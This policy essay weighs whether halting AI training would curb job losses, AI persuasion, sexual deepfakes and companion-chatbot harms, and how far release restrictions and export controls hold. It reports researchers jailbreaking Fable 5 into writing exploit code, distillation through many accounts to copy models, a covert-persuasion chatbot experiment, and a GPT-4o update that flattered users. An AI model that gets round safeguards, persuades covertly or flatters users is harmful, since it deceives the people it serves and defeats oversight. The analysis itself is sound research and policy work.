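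The decline began in rich countries, perhaps because companies there adopted chatbots first or because they moved the work abroad. Fortune (2026) reported in May that offshore call-centre employment was still growing. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when AI lowers the language barrier. But relocation alone would leave the worldwide total about the same.

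Early models were already useful for this work. SIEPR describes a study of a large call centre where an AI assistant raised agents' productivity by 15%, with most of the gain going to novices. If every call centre matched that and call volumes stayed the same, they would need about 13% fewer agents, more than twice the fall so far. The large operators are aiming for bigger cuts. TP wants to save €150 to 170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50%. If existing AI agents are good enough for these plans, a halt to training would not interfere with them.

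### Programmers, and the effect of a new model

Researchers have the best chance of separating the two causes in software, because they know when each model came out and can often see when a programmer started using AI. Two studies from 2026 tried this and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, because programmers from the same year might have been using AI undetected. Their main measure was commits, the batches of changes that programmers save as they work. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought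 it to 180%.

Much of this gain disappeared before it reached finished products. The number of projects people worked on rose by 50%, but releases, the packaged versions ready for others to use, rose by only 30%. More new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues think human work such as reviewing code limits how much of the gain reaches the final product. In their model, even unlimited automatic code-writing would raise final output by only a finite amount. Better AI models could loosen this limit if they produced code that needed less review, and wider use of existing models in the later stages could also loosen it.

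Demirer and colleagues then looked only at programmers who had adopted a tool within three weeks of its launch, to find out whether the gains came from better models or from practice. For users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the gain fell and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's newest models. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Programmers who adopted GitHub's code-completion tool in 2022, when its model did not change, showed no such rise. They conclude that better models mattered more than practice.

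In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found no such effect. They studied a software company whose technology chief called in June 2025 for programmers to double their output within a year, measured by pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The data covered 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active programmer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

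To isolate AI's effect, they compared each programmer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when someone started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. At the level of use the company had reached by April 2026, AI raised output by an estimated 46%. But after the release of each of three new Claude models, including Opus 4.5, the output of people who used AI did not rise significantly more than that of colleagues who didn't use it.

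Both results are fragile. The company comparison is imprecise because only 36 programmers there were working without AI after the last of the three releases. The method also misses any benefit that reached everyone at once, for example through the company's automated code reviewers. The GitHub data end about four weeks after Opus 4.5 appeared. Demirer and colleagues found that even people who adopt non-AI tools have a burst of activity that fades within about five weeks, so some of the jump could come from enthusiasm for a new model.

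There is better evidence that new models lead people to use AI more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written with AI rose fastest after the release of Opus 4.5. In the GitHub data, adoption of Claude Code rose sharply around the release of Opus 4. Stopping new models would therefore probably slow adoption as well, so the invented calculation understates the effect of a halt, at least for software.

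Halting training would not stop adoption, though. Use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex jumped in June 2025 when the company gave it internet access, a change to the product rather than a new model. Some obstacles also have little to do with the model. The company in the second study put no limits on its programmers' use of AI tools, yet it took ten months to double its output and got no statistically significant gain from AI in its older code.

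Neither study measured employment. Reviewers at the company ended up with twice as many pull requests each, so AI created work for people. But the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated reviewers took over more of the work. SIEPR reports that US job postings for software developers grew faster over the past year than postings for other occupations. *The Capability Transfer* cites payroll data in which employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 20% below its late-2022 peak by September 2025. Both could be true if firms are mostly looking for experienced developers.

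### How fast employers might adjust

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could wipe out roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. An earlier version of the payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), cites this forecast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives two reasons for expecting more disruption than earlier technologies caused. AI may substitute for human thinking in general rather than particular skills, and it may change the economy much faster. He calls lasting job loss undesirable but sees a "decent possibility" that it will happen whatever companies and governments do.

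In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He makes an exception for recursive self-improvement, which he takes seriously but isn't very worried about. He expects jobs to change radically, but as he and Kapoor did earlier, he compares AI to electricity, whose economic effects took decades to appear. He also worries about people acting on the wrong forecast. Someone who stops building skills because they assume AI will replace them loses years of learning if AI instead makes skilled people more productive.

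The present figures mostly support Narayanan's view. SIEPR cites a US Census Bureau survey in which about 20% of firms use AI. Only 5% report any effect on employment, and gains are as common as losses. Similarly, firms bought personal computers throughout the 1980s, but the economic returns did not become visible until the late 1990s.

Job losses would have to speed up sharply for Amodei's forecast to come true. In the payroll data, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. To reach half its November 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall by another 44% from its June 2026 level. The comparison is rough, because these young workers are not exactly the group in the forecast. Amodei could still be right, since he expects much more capable models than those that firms have been using.

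If adoption is as slow as Narayanan thinks, workers already have much of the time to adjust that a halt would give them. In Amodei's view, the threat to many jobs comes from models that nobody has built yet, so a halt could protect those jobs for as long as it lasted. He nevertheless opposes a halt and wants governments to slow job losses in other ways.

### Policies aimed at employers and workers

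Policies triggered by layoffs help some of the people affected much more than others. Requiring employers to give notice of layoffs would help a call-centre agent whose site is closing, because the agent could look for work while still being paid. It would not help a graduate who was never hired, and the payroll data suggest that not being hired is the more common problem.

Wage insurance compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job, so it also leaves out first-time jobseekers, who have no previous wage to insure. Amodei lists it among the measures that could soften job losses. If a call-centre agent who earned $20,000 a year finds work at $16,000, insurance that covers half the difference pays $2,000. According to Revelio Labs, half of the call-centre workers who change jobs in the middle-income countries it studied move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for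 less pay. Wage insurance would suit these workers well.

Amodei also suggests training grants, help in matching workers to employers, and tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs. Only 10.8% of the call-centre workers who move get into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher. Retraining might raise that share, as long as AI does not reduce hiring in those fields too. The tax incentives could hurt young people, because a firm that gets a tax break for keeping its current staff may have even less reason to hire new ones. A subsidy for hiring beginners would address the hiring gap directly.

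A government could also tax automation. In the invented example, a tax that held adoption to 30% would keep displacement at 18% even after better models arrived, while a halt that let adoption reach 60% would leave displacement at 24%. But the tax would discourage useful applications of existing models along with harmful ones, and officials would have to decide when software had replaced a worker. A halt would not require such judgements about individual employers.

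If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Amodei thinks governments will probably have to pay long-term income support to a significant fraction of the workforce. He mentions a universal basic income, which could be financed by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains. Irwin and Brown report that the economist Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, would rather maintain full employment than rely on cash payments, and would use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Sperling's approach gives people work as well as money, and a tight labour market lets them demand better pay. While economists disagree about AI's role in job losses, both approaches have an advantage over a halt, because they can help people who are out of work for any reason, whereas a halt helps only to the extent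 that new models are the cause.

Companies could also build a different kind of AI. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue that too much research aims at replacing people and too little at assisting them. They propose "white-box" agents, which would show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that a person could intervene. In their example, if coding agents produced only finished programs and no readable code, programmers could not inspect or improve the work, so the agents would tend to replace them. Lawyers and doctors may face something like this now, because AI companies have few records of how these professionals get from a problem to an answer.

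The payroll data give this idea some support, since young people's employment has fallen mainly where AI automates tasks. But the pattern may reflect the occupations more than the design of the tools. The records needed to train an assistant can also train a replacement, and Unger and Narayanan note that companies are already gathering them for that purpose. Even an assistant that works as intended can reduce employment if it lets three people do the work of four and demand does not grow.

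A training halt could also hinder this plan. Some improvements need only better software around an existing model, but a model needs further training to learn from records of professional work. Whether a halt allowed that would depend on how it treated post-training. A rule that limited only the most capable models would still allow smaller, specialised assistants.

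## Persuasion, sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots

A halt that covered only the most capable models would still allow the tools used to cause several social harms. People do not necessarily need the most capable model to sway voters, make fake nude pictures of a classmate or keep lonely teenagers chatting. A better model would help more with some of these harms than with others, and researchers have measured how much it helps with persuasion.

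### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each person of a set position on one of 707 issues. The researchers then compared people's opinions, on a scale of 0 to 100, with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

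Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. The gain was similar, at 1.8 points, among open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, which is the best test of the effect of size. Among commercial models, which each developer post-trains differently, there was no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness. Grok-3, probably the largest model in the study, moved opinion by 9.1 points, while a much smaller GPT-4o moved it by 11.8.

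Post-training made more difference than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were about the same size, yet the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computation, a developer would need about 160 times as much to get the same gain from size alone. Prompting a model to argue with facts and evidence, rather than just be persuasive, also raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and anyone with access to a chatbot can write that instruction.

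The researchers also took Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and had a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the small model had taken about 7.5 × 10²³ operations, so even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, with its limit of 10²⁴, would have allowed it. (The model that chose the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the small one had help. But models that good would still exist after a halt.)

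A halt to large training runs would therefore remove the weakest of these three ways to make a chatbot more persuasive. A halt that also covered post-training would do more, though a campaign could still change its chatbot's prompts. The estimate of the effect of size comes from models available by May 2025, and a linear extrapolation from past models could miss something new, such as an agent that befriends a voter over several months.

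### Winning arguments in tests and in daily life

AI models are already more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours, but the models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In one test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

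The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the models only tied with debaters who had practised against them. Across the experiments, persuasion closely tracked the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and participants were bad at telling the false claims from the true ones. Models behind the frontier can also write quickly.

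Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in these experiments, had not agreed to sit through an argument. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used the ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about it.

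The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert effect could easily be zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a finer scale that combined three questions, it was just large enough to detect and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economics. But low exposure explains only part of the weak result. Adjusting for the people it missed doubles the estimated effect, but that is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark probably persuades less than a sustained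 argument. Participants in the covert group were also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

A more capable model might find more openings or hide its intent better, but it could not make someone who wants a recipe talk about income policy. The experiment may also understate what a determined company could do, because Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade.

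A hypothetical example shows why the number of conversations matters. If one voter in a hundred has an openly persuasive conversation and it moves them by 10 points, average opinion shifts by 0.1 points. By the 2025 estimate, using a model trained with ten times the computation would raise that shift to about 0.12 points. Doubling the number of conversations with the original model would raise it to 0.2 points.

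In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that persuasion on the scale these tests suggest has not appeared outside them. Campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to the technology, so he would expect to see it working. Its absence is some evidence that the main limit is reaching people, though a successful covert campaign would also be hard to see.

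Rules on deployment and use fit this harm better than a halt, at least for companies that can be inspected. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask a chatbot the same questions over time, since covert persuasion has to show up in its answers. A government could also limit the length and speed of replies from campaign chatbots, which would remove much of the advantage found in the 2026 experiments. Foreign propagandists would ignore such a limit and could run a small open model without auditors seeing it.

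### A newer model that refused

There is some evidence that a newer model can reduce a harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Several frontier models could strengthen the belief as well as weaken it, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. If a halt had come before GPT-5.2, people might have kept using models that would more readily mislead them.

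This argument against a halt is weaker than it looks. Developers train models to refuse, and they could often train older models to refuse too. Costello and colleagues also found that instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. And a propagandist can keep using an older model that does not refuse.

Newer models are not always more truthful, either. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims about 13 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older. The GPT-4o update that made the model more persuasive also lowered its share of accurate claims by about 13 points. Whether the next model is more truthful depends largely on what its developer rewards in training.

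### Where sexual deepfakes come from

A sexual deepfake is an image or video in which AI has removed a real person's clothes or put the person into a sexual scene without their consent. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 of them on one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. They estimate that Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, produced about 42% of the images, and that Wan, an open video model, produced about two thirds of the videos. These shares are approximate because they depend on a commercial detector's estimate of which model made each file.

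Making sexual deepfakes doesn't require a frontier model. According to Cui and colleagues, one of the Stable Diffusion models needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have. Users can adapt it to a particular victim with a small add-on file trained on as few as 20 photographs. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined 34,440 downloadable model variants that imitate celebrities and found the tag "sex" or "sexy" more than 5,000 times.

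People without technical skills can use a website instead. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that websites for "nudifying" pictures of real people get over 40 million unique visitors a month.

New models have made this harm worse before. Earlier deepfakes relied on face-swapping software that only skilled users could operate, and the victims were mostly famous women. On 4chan, 56% of the deepfakes showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in previous research. Cui and colleagues attribute the shift partly to technology that is easier to use. The comparison exaggerates the shift, though, because a leading site in the earlier research allowed only celebrity targets.

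Further progress in video generation could still do damage. About a third of the 4chan material was video, mostly clips of five to eight seconds, and the video model needed three times as much memory as the image model. Longer clips from models that need less memory would probably mean more victims. A halt would prevent that only if it covered video generators, but the proposals focus on large general-purpose models.

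A company's decision about a product can matter more than either. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could have Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, alter photographs of real people on request. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is over 270,000 a day, while the 4chan board averaged about 590. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first counts everything a service generated and the second counts what people posted in one place, often in more explicit form. Even so, open models had been available for years when Grok's image editing produced images on this scale. Making abuse easy for ordinary users of a large platform added a great deal of harm without requiring a new capability, and xAI could have prevented it by restricting the feature.

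### What the laws on sexual deepfakes require

Governments have mostly responded with rules on sharing, hosting and selling. The main ones for images of adults differ in whom they bind:

| Law | People who make or share images | Platforms | Makers of the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law (Take It Down Act, 2025) | Sharing is a crime; making or keeping an image is not | Must act on a valid removal request within 48 hours and look for identical copies | No rule |
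| England and Wales | Making and sharing are both crimes | Must take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering the images, and remove those they know of | Crime to make a tool intended for such images |
| European Union (AI Act ban, from December 2, 2026) | Ban extends to those who deploy the AI systems | Separate duties under the Digital Services Act | May not sell systems built for this purpose or lacking reasonable safeguards |

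The Take It Down Act helps victims whose pictures are already circulating, but it does nothing about pictures that stay on the maker's computer, and it leaves nudification websites free to operate under federal law. Some states go further. Mai and colleagues report that Minnesota prohibits anyone who controls a website or software from letting users nudify an identifiable person, unless using the tool takes substantial skill. This targets the easy-to-use services, which probably produce most of the images. It may miss the skilled producers on 4chan, who make images for others on request and the most prolific of whom posted 780.

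The English offence depends on what a tool's maker intended, so a general-purpose chatbot such as Grok would probably fall outside it. The European ban is broader in this respect. The version negotiators agreed in May covers systems without reasonable safety measures as well as those built for abuse, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. But the AI Act's general definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so national criminal law will probably have to deal with a teenager who nudifies a classmate at home.

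*The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that on the day the ban took effect, the European Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. App stores are a useful place to intervene because many small developers reach their customers through them.

Enforcement has been slow. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X over Grok in January 2026. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to the Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on the Grok platform. The European Commission is also investigating under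 the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. The Grok case suggests that it should enforce existing rules, since the company was identifiable, large and already subject to regulation.

Enforcement is much harder against people who use open models at home. Mai and colleagues point out that developers who want to comply face another obstacle. The United States has no exemption that lets approved organisations test whether a system can produce images of child sexual abuse, and Britain's is not yet in operation. A developer may therefore have to promise that its safeguards work without being able to test them fully.

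### Companion chatbots and children

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant. The evidence that these products hurt people is weaker than the evidence on deepfakes, because the harm develops slowly and could have other causes. In a four-week trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025, nearly 1,000 adults used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and dependence and less contact with other people. The researchers randomly assigned features such as voice, but participants decided how long to spend, so people who were already lonely may have used it more.

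The most serious allegations concern teenagers, whom that trial did not include. Several American families have sued Character.AI or OpenAI, claiming that a chatbot contributed to a child's suicide. Individual cases cannot show how common this is or what would have happened without the chatbot, but the severity of the possible outcome is a reason to take precautions that have little downside.

New York and California have laws of this kind. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires such a procedure. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take breaks and must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People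 injured by a violation can sue. These duties would continue during a halt. Neither law prohibits companies from designing companions to be hard to leave, which may be the larger problem.

New models could make companions safer or more absorbing, and OpenAI's record contains examples of both. In October 2025 the company compared an updated GPT-5 with the previous version on deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The update behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, up from 77%. In conversations where the user showed signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot, the figure rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI wrote the standard and graded the answers, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But even a modest improvement would matter, because OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of its users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. With 700 million users, that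 would be about a million people.

Six months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o within days because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and people tend to reward flattery.

Both of these were updates to a model already in service. A halt to new pre-training would not have prevented either, but a strict limit on post-training might have blocked both, including the better one. A halt would therefore work better if it exempted safety updates. Older models can also stay in use without a halt. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers. Some complained because they had grown attached to it.

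### Which of these harms depends most on new models

Persuasion depends more on frontier progress than sexual deepfakes or companion chatbots do, though less than many people fear. Larger models persuade somewhat better, other things being equal, and future agents might find ways to reach people that current chatbots lack. For now, prompts, post-training and above all the number of persuasive conversations matter more than model size.

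A companion chatbot with a better memory and a more natural voice would probably hold people's attention longer, but one that recognises distress more reliably could save lives, so it is unclear whether halting training would help or hurt users. Companies make the most important decisions, such as what behaviour to reward and whether to admit children, whichever model they have.

Of the three harms, sexual deepfakes depend least on further AI training. Better video generators could still add to the harm, but they need not be frontier models. For still images, a halt would have had to begin before Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 to make much difference.

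## How far restrictions on release can hold

Anyone has been able to download Stable Diffusion since 2022, and no law can now retrieve the copies. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still change or withdraw it. But this control protects the public only while the model's dangerous abilities are hard to get elsewhere, and the cost of reproducing any given ability keeps falling.

### Why capabilities spread

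Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat training as two conversions. A developer turns money into computation by paying for chips, then turns the computation into performance by running a training algorithm. If *i* is the money spent, *b* the number of operations it buys and *p* the performance of the finished model, then

*b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) and *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

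Here *f*ₕ is how much computation a given sum buys, and *f*ₐ is how much performance the algorithm achieves with that computation. Engineers keep improving both, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. The *performance effect* is that a given budget also buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders can reach levels no one has reached before.

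Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates would halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months, so a $1,000 training run would cost about $6 four years later. The actual cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, fell by a similar amount, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The price of GPT-3's performance fell only a little more slowly, dropping tenfold in two years.

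Suppose a model that is very good at hacking costs $500 million to train today. If costs kept falling at the rate seen in image recognition, another developer could match it in three years for about $11 million. A company that still spent $500 million would then get a model that would cost over $22 billion to train today. These figures are rough, because language models may not follow the same trend and a developer also needs data and skilled researchers.

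The leading companies will usually discover a dangerous capability first, so a rule that covers only those few can catch it early but can't contain it for long. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

The leaders' advantage matters less where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further improvement is of little use, and small developers have caught up. Voice cloning may be close to its ceiling, because once listeners can't tell a clone from the real speaker, a better clone doesn't help a fraudster. Hacking has no obvious ceiling, since defenders improve too. Restrictions on the best models should therefore help more against cyberattacks than against voice fraud.

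### How far behind the open models are

Researchers can measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI did this in late 2025 with an index that combines many benchmarks, and found an average lag of about three months. Other estimates, from 2026, are less exact, ranging from "a few months" to "less than a year".

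All of these estimates of how far open models lag behind the leader could mislead someone planning defences. An open model may match the leader on benchmarks but do worse on long, messy tasks, in which case the real lag is longer. The lag also depends on the starting date. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in October, the lag is six months from release but nine from the end of training. Defenders get the extra three months only if the developer warns them.

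Distillation can shorten the lag. The copier sends the stronger model a large number of questions, often through many accounts, and trains its own model on the answers. The copier then has much less work to do in finding out what good answers look like, though it still needs a decent model to start from.

Buying a model's answers costs far less than building a leading system from scratch. Anthropic charged $125 per million output tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes) for Claude Mythos Preview, so a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $125,000. Whether a million answers would be enough depends on the skill being copied.

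A developer can refuse requests that look like attempts to copy its model. According to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 passes such requests to a weaker model, as it does with requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Blocking answers about hacking should also make hacking skills harder to copy directly. But AISI thinks those skills increasingly come from general programming ability, and a developer selling a coding assistant has to let customers see the code it writes.

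### Using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks this kind of spread makes it impossible to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands permanently. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes policies that target the frontier, wherever it happens to be, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. The frontier requires huge and therefore visible computing clusters, but a fixed capability needs less and less computing power until it runs on a gaming computer, often within a couple of years.

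Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

Toner criticizes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, guard model weights and build safeguards into models, so that malicious people never get AI they could use to cause a catastrophe. She accepts the danger and is open to all three measures, but she objects to the goal of keeping such AI from malicious people indefinitely.

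Instead she would treat the lag as an *adaptation buffer*, the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could help power companies and hospitals rework their security, software firms could build the newest abilities into defensive tools, and everyone could plan how to recover from a large attack. Limited delays to release lengthen the buffer, and so does better forecasting, which lets defenders start sooner.

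If restrictions aim only to delay harm, they do less than their supporters often want, but they are easier to justify, because a restriction that fails after nine months may still have been worth having. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nonproliferation has a single point of failure is much weaker if defenders use the time to build other defences. Otherwise, the delay does little more than postpone the harm.

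Toner is not sure the buffers will be long enough. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Something like this may have begun on a small scale with the attack software that criminals used in autumn 2026.

A buffer also ends when the first route to wide availability opens. Suppose a developer plans to publish its model's weights after 24 months, a thief would get them after 15, and a rival would match the model and publish its own weights after 9. The buffer is then 9 months. Persuading the developer to wait another year would not lengthen it, but slowing the rival by three months would extend it to 12 months.

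### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic tried to create such a buffer with Project Glasswing, which it announced on April 7, 2026. The programme gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) named eleven outside partners at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the restricted release a departure from how companies had previously released such models. By early June, Anthropic was expanding the project to around 200 organisations in over 15 countries, all of which had to meet its security requirements (9to5Mac, 2026).

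On June 9, nine weeks after the launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic was therefore now withholding only some of the model's abilities from the public.

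The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and responses and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who finds a small gap tends to reach only harmless material. Anthropic also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse.

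Most customers rarely notice the classifiers. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports early data in which at least 95% of sessions ran without falling back on the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. But that figure covers all users, and people whose job is to find software flaws would be blocked far more often. In October, Anthropic introduced three access tiers with fewer blocks for security professionals who qualify.

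Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It tries to ensure that a jailbreak either unlocks very little or takes a lot of effort to find. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and it knew of none for Fable 5 at the end of June. Such restrictions can fail partially and be repaired, which is an advantage over publishing a model's weights.

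### The June 2026 export controls

The US government intervened three days after the release of Fable 5, although it had just chosen a voluntary approach. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licences for releasing models.

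On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The letter did not mention Americans, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

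| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | General public | Selected partners |
| June 12 | Government requires a licence for foreign access | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | Government exempts certain trusted partners | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| June 30 | Government lifts the requirement | No customers | Approved US organisations |
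| July 1 | Anthropic restores general access | General public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for 19 days. Some reports give 18, counting to the end of the controls, and others round up to 20. The government did not order a training halt, and Anthropic's older models stayed in service throughout.

The government acted because of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

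If that is right, attackers could still get what this jailbreak offered elsewhere after Fable 5 was switched off. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but others were raising the same question. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked the department whether open-weight models still in public use had the same capability, and whether it had tested all models against the same standard.

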